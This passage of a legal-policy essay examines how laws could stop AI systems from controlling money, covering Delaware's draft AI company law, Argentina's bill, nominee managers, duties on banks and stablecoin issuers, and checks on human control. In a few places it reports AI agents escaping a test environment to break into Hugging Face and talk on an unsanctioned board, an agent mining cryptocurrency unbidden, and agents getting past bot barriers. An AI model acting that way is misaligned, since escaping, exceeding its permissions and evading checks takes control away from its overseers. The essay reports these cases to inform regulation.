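Delaware's behaviour supports his account of the incentives. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken's review of the state's plan, reports that Delaware gets over $2 billion, about a third of its revenue, from company fees and taxes, and that Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. The Secretary of State has indicated that income from AI-run companies is part of the reason for the plan. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the investor Mark Cuban urged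 states to let people incorporate with an AI agent because "First to market makes a killing".

The argument is much stronger against a ban on forming AI-run companies than against a ban on letting AI systems control money. A company can choose where to register, but if it keeps its money in an Ohio bank, Ohio can regulate the account. Competition for registrations helps the company avoid the ban only if it can also move its money out of regulators' reach, as it can with cryptocurrency.

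### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a type of company that an AI agent must manage. AICs could operate only in a sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials may waive some rules. They could deal only with companies and other entities, not with individuals.

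| Subject | The draft's terms | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a Delaware entity and not another AIC | The member's own owners may be unknown to the public |
| Capital | Assets must exceed debts plus a minimum amount, and cash must at least equal that minimum | The Secretary of State sets the amount later |
| Logs | The AI agent documents every action in a signed record | The agent under scrutiny writes the evidence |
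| Disclosure | Trading partners learn who the member is, that its liability is limited, when the test ends and where to complain | Records submitted to the sandbox's officials are exempt from public disclosure |
| Business | Any lawful purpose except banking | Investing and trading cryptocurrency |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State may suspend a test at once and order the company dissolved | Whether the member can in fact switch off the agent, as it must swear it can |
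| Length | 30 months for the sandbox and 24 for each test; the law expires 36 months after enactment | What happens to a company still operating at expiry |

The member is not liable for the company's debts merely because it owns the company. It can become liable if the company lacked adequate capital at the time of the harm, because a court may then treat the company as the member's agent or instrument. Even if the company had adequate capital, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft's definition of "wilful" favours victims because it includes violations the member should have recognised.

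The capital rules could expose the member to far more. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and a company with $300,000 in cash and no other assets causes a $1 million loss. It needs more than $1.1 million in assets to cover the loss and the minimum, so it is more than $800,000 short. The draft obliges the member to keep the company adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce that duty, so the victim could demand the shortfall from the member. But another section protects the member from the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile these provisions. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes about business law, has questioned whether the new form would protect owners as intended.

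The draft would block Bayern's route for AICs, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member and no operating agreement can change that. But the member may be an ordinary LLC, which could be owned by a nominee, meaning a human who appears as owner or manager but follows another's decisions. A founder could also try to use a memberless LLC as the member. The application form requires a human contact, but that person need not own anything or have power over the agent.

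Some accounts describe safeguards that the June text lacks. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that financial services are off limits and that an attorney would review the logs, but the text excludes only banking and lets officials audit records on request. Fasken describes limits encoded in the AI agent that the agent would have to check before acting. The text does not require this.

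Critics focus on liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage people to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and said, in comments quoted by WHYY, that the state wanted to define where liability falls. The draft also tries to settle how to prove what an AI system knew or intended, which ordinary law leaves open. It presumes that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Fasken doubts that anyone can predict how those presumptions would work in court.

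Representative James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026) about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies. Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he asked for documents dating back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to keep out competitors. Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on the project, and Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

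Meyer noted that the letter arrived days before an election and said he would wait for the political winds to die down. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Comer's party will then lose the power to subpoena the state. At the end of October, the state's AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced it (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The legislature returns in January, and the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

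### Argentina's bill and the humans it still needs

Milei's government sent the bill for a "non-human corporation" to Congress in May 2026 as part of a replacement for the general companies law of 1972. The bill does make human shareholders optional, as Milei claimed, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), relying on legal analyses of the draft, finds three roles that only a human can fill even in its most autonomous format:

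- A legal representative binds the company to any act that needs a person's signature.
- A promoter, who sets the company up, answers without limit for its obligations at formation.
- A compliance officer is necessary wherever rules against money laundering apply.

A director who configures or supervises an AI system also remains answerable for what it does, so Milei's pitch overstates how far the company can do without people. But these duties do not give a human control of the money. The legal representative may have to sign whatever the system has decided, as a nominee would. The promoter becomes liable when the company is formed, so that liability may not cover a loss the company causes three years later. A drafter who wants to keep a human liable would have to extend the liability to later debts and give that person the power to refuse the system's decisions. In early July Congress had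 not decided on the bill.

The Argentine format borrows from the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared assets through smart contracts, usually by letting holders of a token vote. Members of a DAO with no legal form risk personal liability. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal trial court allowed a claim to proceed that token holders were partners liable for the organisation's debts. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as entities with limited liability. The voting process doesn't reveal whether a human or an AI agent holds a token, so an agent with most of the tokens could direct a registered company's money. A ban would have to apply the same duties to DAOs as to other companies, including the duty to have a human who can stop payments.

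### The human-owned A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose another form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only when publicly recorded. The owner would give an AI manager a master key that lets it spend the company's assets and sign its contracts. The manager could then issue limited credentials to other AI systems, such as one that permits purchases up to $100.

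A bank or supplier checks the credential before dealing with the system. Any act without a valid credential has no legal effect. The company is legally responsible for every act that carries one and cannot argue that a subordinate system exceeded its instructions. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although Arbel and colleagues are willing to reconsider this limit if experience shows a need.

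They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a money launderer and a willing supplier both prefer anonymity. AI agents that take significant economic actions would eventually have to register, and businesses would have to check an agent's credentials or share liability for harm it causes. This answers the objection that registration helps only when somebody registers, but it also puts a duty on every business that deals with agents. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance.

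An A-corp would breach the model clause because its manager can spend large sums without approval. Most of the design could still help enforce a ban. The human owner could keep the master key and give the AI manager only a credential with a spending limit. A supplier's software would then reject any payment above the limit. The design's weak point is that a nominee can be registered as the owner of an A-corp as easily as of an LLC.

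### Four remedies and how a nominee defeats them

Suppose an AI system runs a trading company, and the company pays Maria $500 a month to appear as its manager. She signs the documents she receives and asks no questions.

A rule that every company must have a human manager does not stop this arrangement, because Maria is human. The rule would be more useful if it required the manager to have the power to stop any payment and replace the AI system. Investigators could then look for a contract that dismisses her if she refuses a payment, a signed but undated resignation letter, or bank records that show her approving 400 payments in a minute. The number of companies she manages may also show that her role is not real. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified a resident of the island of Sark who was a director of more than a thousand companies and took no real part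 in running them. Personal liability for unlawful payments would make a $500-a-month job far less attractive, except to someone with no assets to lose.

Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system as a director or manager. The company avoids this rule by appointing Maria instead. If a company did appoint an AI system, a supplier who had delivered $5,000 of goods might find that nobody had authority to order them, so the statute should protect people who dealt with the company in good faith. English law has a better tool in the "shadow director", a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow. A ban could treat whoever operates the AI system as a shadow director. Evidence that Maria accepted every proposal the system made would then count against both her and the operator, although an operator who had abandoned the system might be impossible to find.

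Disclosure of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company, would help to identify that operator. The US Treasury currently exempts companies formed in the United States from its reporting rules, so a ban would need its own disclosure rules. If the form required only the names of human owners, Maria could name herself and the AI system would not appear. The form should also require the names of whoever operates any system that chooses payments and whoever can switch it off. Investigators can check the answers by tracing who supplied the company's first funds, who pays for its computers and who receives its profits. A named owner who never takes a dividend while the balance grows for years is probably not the real owner. Giving a false answer should be a crime, as it would be under the Delaware draft, which requires filers to sign under penalty of perjury.

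A state could also refuse to recognise foreign AI-run companies. An AIC would be easy to identify, because its name must include the words "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and its formation document must state that an AI agent manages it. But the AIC could still form an ordinary subsidiary in the state and appoint Maria to run it. A rule on subsidiaries would have to make them name their parent companies and those companies' managers. Loans from the foreign parent, or a contract that sends all the subsidiary's income abroad, would suggest that Maria was a front.

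Refusing to recognise a company at all can also hurt the people the refusal is meant to protect, because a victim may have nobody to sue if courts treat the company as nonexistent. German courts have sometimes treated unrecognised foreign companies as partnerships, which makes the owners personally liable, but that does not help if there are no owners. The Delaware draft has a more careful sanction for AICs that fail to pay their annual tax. They cannot sue in the state's courts, but others can still sue them, and their contracts remain valid.

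### Why courts apply the law of the place of incorporation

If a state requires companies to have human managers, its courts will not automatically apply that rule to a company incorporated elsewhere. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts use the law of the place of incorporation to determine who may manage a company, how its owners vote and what its managers owe them. The Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from several states. A business active in all 50 states cannot follow a different law in each when choosing its board, and investors need to know which rules protect them.

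The doctrine does not cover everything a company does, so the state where a company pollutes a river or deceives a customer can usually apply its own law. Under the Delaware draft, another state's law may likewise govern harm done by an AIC, but Delaware law governs the member's liability. This matches how courts usually treat owners' liability, which they decide under the law of the state where the company was formed. An Ohio company that won a claim against an AIC might therefore be unable to collect from the member's assets, even in an Ohio court.

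The simplest way to avoid the internal affairs doctrine is to regulate payments instead of management. A ban on companies letting AI systems control money in the state regulates conduct, so it applies to Ohio and Delaware companies alike. Requiring every company to have a human manager, however, concerns internal affairs, so that rule needs an express exception to the doctrine. Courts generally follow their own legislature's instructions on which law to apply, but the exception should cover only companies with a strong local connection.

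California has tried something similar by applying some of its rules on shareholders' rights to corporations formed elsewhere that do most of their business in the state and have mostly Californian shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply those rules to a Delaware corporation. Courts in two states can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same company, and the result may depend on who sues first.

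A state has more freedom to decide whether an outside company may do business there at all. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court treated recognition of another state's corporations as a courtesy that a state can withhold. Later cases limit this power. In *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974), the Court held that Mississippi could not refuse to hear a Tennessee cotton merchant's suit over an interstate sale on the ground that the merchant had not registered in Mississippi. A law barring AI-run companies from suing is therefore most likely to be upheld if it applies only to suits over purely local business.

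EU members have even less freedom to restrict companies from other EU countries. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple registered a company in Britain, then an EU member, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. The Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch, though it could act against actual fraud. A member state would have to show that its rule on AI-run companies served an important public interest and was proportionate. Companies from Delaware or Argentina do not have this protection under EU law, but a treaty may give them something similar. Germany, for example, agreed in 1954 to recognise companies formed in the United States.

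These limits suggest the following additions to the model clause:

> 8. A company that holds money in this state must have a human manager who can stop any payment and replace any AI system that chooses payments.
>
> 9. If the managers usually follow an AI system's decisions, whoever operates the system has the same duties and liabilities as a manager.
>
> 10. A company formed in this state dissolves after 30 days without a human who owns part of it, directly or through other companies. No agreement can change this. A charity may have a human director instead.
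>
> 11. Paragraphs 8 and 9 apply wherever the company was formed. A company that breaks them may not sue in this state over local business, but others may sue it, and its contracts remain valid.

Maria's employer would violate paragraph 8 if she could not stop a payment, even though she is human. If she had that power and never used it, paragraph 9 would extend the liability to the operator of the AI system. A foreign AI-run company with an account at a local bank would also have to comply. The paragraphs are much less effective against a company that keeps its cryptocurrency in a self-custody wallet, because it may be impossible to say which state the company holds that money in.

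## Placing duties on banks, wallet providers and AI companies

A court cannot fine software, so a ban must place every duty on a person or a company. The model clause so far binds owners and managers, but some of them will hide or lie. Financial laws therefore usually place duties on gatekeepers too, the firms that money or AI activity must pass through. A gatekeeper helps only if it can tell that an AI system is making a payment and can do something about it.

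### Account holders and their banks

Account holders are the best informed, because they know that they gave an agent a login, and they can usually cancel that login. A ban could require them to tell the bank when they let software make payments, and to keep a way of stopping it. This duty would not work for owners who lie, owners who have disappeared, or people who do not know that their software is earning money, as when an agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency.

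US banks must obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, and a date of birth if the customer is human. For a company, they must generally also identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one individual who controls it. That individual must be human, so if an AI system runs the company, the bank records whichever human the company names. Maria, the $500-a-month nominee, would satisfy this requirement. Banks also make these checks mainly when the account opens, so an owner who passes them and later gives the login to an AI agent has broken no identity rule.

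A bank can see the amount, time and recipient of each payment, but knows much less about who chose them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, warns that banks may see little of the agents that other companies build and connect through merchants or data-sharing links. A duty to refuse all agents would therefore make banks guess which payments came from agents. It would be more practical to require banks to offer a separate login for agents, ask customers whether software can pay from the account, and enforce the limits on that login. The bank would still miss a clerk who enters whatever an AI system proposes, because it would see only an authorised employee making a payment.

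### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Whoever bears a loss has a reason to prevent it, so liability rules affect how well these duties would work. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy a laptop for under $500, and it spends $2,000 from her bank account. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. As the Consumer Bankers Association explains, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days, but there is no limit after that. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised.

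However, the laptop purchase may not count as unauthorised. The limits may not apply when a consumer gives her card or login to someone who then exceeds her instructions, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If this exception covers AI agents, the consumer bears the whole $2,000. Regulation E also describes an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by "a person other than the consumer", and software is not a person. A court might therefore treat the purchase as the consumer's own, made with a tool, which would also leave her with the loss, or it might attribute the purchase to the company that operates the agent.

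Credit cards raise a similar problem. Regulation Z limits the cardholder's loss to $50, but not if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and an owner who sends an agent shopping has given it some authority. The card networks promise cardholders that they will pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, but that promise also depends on what counts as unauthorised. It is uncertain whether Regulation E covers cryptocurrency. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so a company whose treasury agent pays the wrong supplier would usually bear the loss.

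Commentators disagree about who is more exposed. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, writes that consumers' use of agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Kelvin Chen, the association's head of policy, worries more about consumers. He told American Banker, in *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, that people could lose all their funds without knowing how to get relief. The association's members would save money if the exception applied, but in its paper the association calls the point unclear "at best" and expects more disputes either way.

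Suing the AI company would not help most consumers either. People at the association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, because legal costs are high and the terms of most online tools rule out class actions.

A ban should link liability to the separate login. If the agent bought the $2,000 laptop through that login, the bank would refund the full amount because it should have blocked the payment. If the consumer had secretly given the agent her ordinary password, she would bear the loss. The bank and the consumer would then both have a reason to use the separate login. The rule should keep existing protection against thieves, since a thief can also hijack an agent.

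### Card networks and exchanges

A card network handles payments for thousands of banks, so it can see purchases that no single merchant can. It can also recognise agents that identify themselves, for example through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Its greatest advantage is that its rules bind banks and merchants by contract. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests extending private rules of this kind to AI developers as an alternative to legislation, which it considers unlikely soon and perhaps unnecessary.

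A statute could require the card networks to label agents' payments and enforce the 30-day total on each card. The networks would miss payments made by an agent that types the owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page. If only cards were subject to strict duties, agents could also switch to stablecoins, which may be cheaper to use but may give consumers fewer protections.

Cryptocurrency exchanges are better placed to monitor money moving to an agent's own wallet. They check customers' identities, so they know who bought the tokens and which address received them. In the United States, they must also report suspicious transactions. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-custody wallet, EU law already requires the exchange to assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. A ban could also require exchanges to ask whether an AI system has the private key and whether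 a human has a copy. The exchange could not verify the answers, but a false one would be useful evidence later. Exchanges would miss tokens that an agent earns and spends without converting them into ordinary money.

### The power to freeze stablecoins

Stablecoin issuers can block money in wallets they did not supply. The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) lets an approved issuer issue stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy its tokens or prevent their transfer, and obeys those orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) notes that regulators can stop an issuer that breaks the Act from issuing more stablecoins.

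The GENIUS Act and its main federal rule take effect on 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), and from July 2028 exchanges may not deal in non-compliant stablecoins. The Treasury has proposed that foreign issuers must also be able to obey US orders. It is considering whether trading platforms should check that a token's smart contract includes functions to seize, freeze and destroy the token (O'Donoghue, in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*).

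This power suits a federal ban better than a state one. The GENIUS Act defines a lawful order as one made under federal law, so an Ohio court enforcing an Ohio ban could not issue one. The Act separately requires issuers to have the technical means to block transactions that violate state law, so a state could argue, though less strongly, that issuers must block transactions that violate its ban.

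An order must also identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity", so an agency could not tell Circle to freeze every address that an AI system uses without first finding each one. The AI system could move the tokens while the agency was obtaining the order.

Issuers will not be much help in finding those addresses. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that the Treasury's proposal would generally require issuers to check only customers who deal with them directly, though issuers would still need to be able to block later transfers between other holders. If Circle sells $1 million in USDC to an exchange, and the exchange sends $500 of it to an agent's address, Circle has identified only the exchange.

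Much of this could still change. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reported on 5 November that the rules on money laundering and customer identification were still only proposals. The agencies could still add a question about AI agents for direct customers. But stablecoin rules cannot cover tokens that have no issuer. Ether has none, so no company could have frozen the ether that AIxbt lost.

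### Wallet makers, AI developers and cloud hosts

Makers of self-custody wallets usually cannot see what a user does after installing the software. The GENIUS Act also exempts them by excluding developers of self-custody software from its definition of a digital asset service provider. A ban could require new wallets to include a spending limit for agents or a human's signature for larger payments. This would protect careful owners from mistakes but would not stop anyone determined to avoid the ban, because an agent can generate its own private key and needs no commercial wallet. Restrictions on publishing wallet software would also invite the same free-speech challenge as a ban on publishing an agent's code.

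An AI developer can see more when it runs the model on its own servers, because it receives the owner's instructions and the model's requests to use a payment tool. However, it may not know whether a human approves the payment afterwards. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies already prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about "financial activities and credit" without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review certain financial advice and decisions that affect consumers.

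These rules still allow payments, since ChatGPT and Claude can both trade through Coinbase for Agents. They are also terms of service, which a company can rewrite when it wants to sell a new product. A statute could turn the useful parts into duties to record payment requests, apply the owner's limits and cut off a customer when a court orders it.

Developers can fail to notice what AI agents do, even on their own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation found that over 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The incident did not involve payments, but it suggests that keeping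 records is not enough unless someone monitors them. A duty on developers also fails to cover models that anyone can download, because the developer plays no part once an owner runs the model on another computer.

Cloud hosts, which rent out computers, know who pays and how much computing power each customer uses, but they do not normally monitor what the customer's programs do. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers. A ban could extend these checks to all customers and require hosts to shut down any server that a court names. The models tested in RepliBench had particular difficulty with identity checks, so the checks might slow an agent trying to rent computers by itself. They would do little to stop a human from renting a server for the agent, and nothing to stop an agent running on a home computer.

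### Warner's bill to admit agents

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants large platforms to accept AI agents that act for users. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, would give users the right to choose an agent to act for them "on the same terms as a user". It would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Its definition of online providers includes personal finance, and the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Warner's office gives online banking as an example. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

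A large bank could therefore have to admit agents that a ban required it to refuse. Warner's bill would override inconsistent state laws, probably including a state rule that made such banks refuse every agent. If Congress wanted both a ban and a right of access, it would have to limit that right to agents the ban allows.

Senator Mark Warner's main argument is about competition. A bank or shopping site that could exclude outside agents might admit only its own, which could steer customers towards the company's products. His office's *AI AGENT Act* adds that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave like a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put another person's interests first.

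Supporters of a ban also have a reason to like the bill. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, agents would use a separate interface instead of posing as the user in the user's browser. The platform could then recognise, limit and block them. A ban that removed this interface would encourage owners to share their passwords with agents, and the bank would no longer be able to tell when an agent was acting.

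The objection is that requiring platforms to admit agents lets in more of them, including hijacked ones. A platform may refuse an agent for security reasons, but it must report the refusal, give the agent's provider time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft), and defend its decision if the provider appeals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the scheme's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, are not yet in place. The bill also doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, and only tells the FTC to set up a working group and develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government.

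A ban could borrow several of the bill's duties, with changes:

- **Registration.** Providers must register with the FTC before their agents get access, and a person who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider. The FTC may let providers vouch for themselves at first. A ban would need a fuller entry that names the owner, the accounts and addresses the agent uses, and whoever can switch it off.
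- **Loyalty.** An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. This would help a consumer whose agent takes secret commissions. It is the least useful duty for a ban, because an agent can loyally control any amount of money.
- **Security.** An agent must protect the user's data, keep records in real time and not pass its authority to another agent without specific permission. Users must be able to revoke access easily. These rules fit a ban well, and the rule on passing authority would make it harder to split a large payment among helpers. A ban should drop the user's right to have records deleted, which would let an owner destroy evidence.

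The draft places these duties on the agent itself, which cannot be punished. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and is responsible for the agent's violations when they form "a pattern or practice". A ban should make the provider responsible from the first violation.

### Draft duties and what they cover

These duties could follow the paragraphs on companies in the model clause:

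> An owner who lets an AI system pay from an account must tell the firm that keeps the account. The firm must give the system a separate login and refuse any payment from it that the firm's own records show is over the limits in paragraph 4, unless a human has approved the payment or a licence allows it. If the firm fails to refuse such a payment, it bears the loss. The owner bears other losses from the system's mistakes, unless the system's provider was at fault. Existing protection against theft still applies. The provider of an AI system that can make payments must register it, keep records of its payments for five years and let the owner stop it at once. If a court names an address, account or server used to break this law, the stablecoin issuer must freeze the tokens, the AI developer must end access to its model, and the cloud host must stop the server.

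The table shows what each gatekeeper could contribute when an agent uses a firm's account or card, holds its own private key, or decides which payments a company's employees make.

| Gatekeeper | Account or card | Agent's own private key | Company that follows the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Knows, and can cancel access | Knows, but may have no key | Knows, unless there is no active human owner |
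| Bank | Can limit a declared agent | Sees only transfers to or from an exchange | Sees a human making payments |
| Card network | Recognises agents that identify themselves | Sees nothing | Sees an ordinary company card |
| Exchange | Can limit a declared agent | Sees tokens entering or leaving the exchange | Knows the company and its human contact |
| Stablecoin issuer | Usually knows only the exchange or wallet company | Can freeze an address, but seldom knows whose it is | Can freeze the company's stablecoins |
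| Self-custody wallet maker | Plays no part | Usually sees nothing after installation | Usually sees nothing after installation |
| AI developer | Sees payment requests if it runs the model | Sees payment requests if it runs the model | Sees the advice, but not whether anyone follows it |
| Cloud host | Knows who rents the server | Knows who rents the server | Knows who rents the server |

No firm in the table sees an agent that holds its own key, runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer, and earns and spends a token that has no issuer. Only the owner has a duty that a court can enforce. A company that carries out an agent's decisions is also hard to recognise, but its bank can freeze the account once investigators prove who makes the decisions. Agents that run entirely on their owners' computers are probably rare now, because agents mostly pay in stablecoins and many rely on models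 that run on a developer's servers. A ban that bound only the firms in the table would give owners a reason to set up agents this way.

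## Checking whether a human or an AI system is in control

If an owner gives an AI agent an ordinary banking password, the agent's logins look to the bank like the owner's. The bank also sees only a human user when a clerk enters whatever an AI system proposes. Whichever firm has the duty to check therefore needs evidence of whether a human or an AI system made the decision behind a payment.

A verifier has to show that a person, and not software using that person's credentials, decided where the money went. Under paragraph 3 of the model clause, approval counts only if a named person saw the amount and the recipient beforehand and was free to refuse. Evidence that a human was involved is not enough, because that person may have opened the account and then given the login to software, or may press the button for every payment without ever disagreeing with the software.

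### Proof of a human when the account opens

Online banks often ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software then checks that the document is genuine, that the selfie matches the document's photograph, and that a live person is in front of the camera. The last check, called a liveness check, may analyse the image for signs of a fake or ask the person to make a gesture.

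The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for all three steps. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met the department's minimum standards for matching selfies to documents, and five met its stricter goals. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports much worse results for the document checks. The only system that rejected fewer than 1% of genuine documents accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes.

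In an earlier round of liveness tests, four systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives a median error rate of 2% for attacks that used screens and printouts, but the worst system failed 88% of the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports wide differences in the latest round too. A statute that required only "a liveness check" would allow even the worst of these products, so the law should set a maximum error rate and require an independent test.

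Fakes are also improving. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites research in which a face animated from a single photograph could pass commercial liveness checks. The paper notes that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, now requires independent tests against injection attacks, in which false video enters the data stream without passing through the camera.

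*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested whether randomly chosen gestures help detect face swaps made in real time. Over 108 sessions, some genuine and some attacks, the gestures improved detection overall, but some helped little or not at all against particular attacks. Gestures also took longer to complete in the attack sessions, which could be another warning sign. This is too few sessions to give a reliable error rate for a bank with millions of customers. The paper also describes a case in which someone authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, so a familiar face on a screen is weak evidence of who is calling or what they have approved.

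Even a perfect check would prove only that a human was present when the account was opened. Maria, the nominee paid $500 a month, would pass it without faking anything. Repeating the check for each large payment would make it harder for an AI agent to move money with only the owner's login, but the person at the camera could still be approving a decision made by the software.

### Personhood credentials and their privacy cost

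People can create a self-custody wallet without opening an account, so there is no account-opening step at which to check whether the user is human. Personhood credentials could fill part of this gap. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in *Personhood credentials* (2024) as a way for people to show online services that they are human without revealing who they are.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such a system, describes three parties: a user, an issuer and a service provider. The issuer confirms that the user is a real person and gives them a digital credential. When a service asks for proof, the user's device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without revealing anything else about the user.

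The result can be no more reliable than the issuer's check. Some schemes scan the iris. Idena, a blockchain that allows one account per person, instead gives participants a type of Turing test, which relies on tasks that people can do and software cannot. That approach is becoming harder to sustain. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on websites protected by puzzles and other barriers to automated visitors, and some of the agents got past every barrier.

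Iris scans are harder to fake but pose a greater privacy risk, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. People who refuse the scan, or who live far from an issuer, could also lose access to payments. Enforcing a ban would create a further conflict with privacy. An investigator who finds an AI system controlling a wallet can learn whose credential it used only if credentials are traceable, which would also let investigators trace the payments of everyone else who has to use one, including people who have never owned an AI agent.

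A personhood credential also does not show who is using it. An issuer could limit each person to one credential, which would stop someone from posing as 1,000 people, but that person could still lend the credential to an AI agent. The credential would add very little for a bank, which already knows its customer's name.

### Registers and credentials for agents

Verifiers could instead identify the software. An agent can sign its requests with a digital certificate, so that a bank or website knows which agent is asking and who is responsible for it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this link between an AI system's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it to the identity checks that banks already make. The link is hard to maintain because an agent can start many copies of itself, hand tasks to other companies' agents and shut the copies down before anyone investigates.

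The largest public trial of a register is ERC-8004, a standard that began operating on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent and receive a token that points to a file describing what the agent does and where to reach it. Other users can then rate the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

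| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| With a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, nearly half of the entries came from transactions that registered several agents at once, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. The ratings were also unreliable, because the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. After removing reviewers who seemed to be fake, Xiong and colleagues found that 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left.

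A government register with an identity check and a penalty for false entries should do better than one that anyone can fill for a few cents, but it would still cover only the owners who register. Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which agents sign their requests to websites, has the same weakness. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested Cloudflare's free blocking tool on seven agents. The tool fully stopped only one, probably because that agent identified itself, and at least four of the others did not take part in the scheme. If a ban led banks to refuse every agent that identified itself, owners would have a good reason to choose agents that did not. A register therefore works best alongside a small legal allowance that only registered agents could use, such as the $100 payments in paragraph 4.

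A valid certificate also doesn't show that a human made the decision. Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company called an A-corp, whose payments would all be traceable to a human owner. That would help in deciding who pays for a loss, but the owner might not have known about any of the payments.

### Detection from behaviour and transaction patterns

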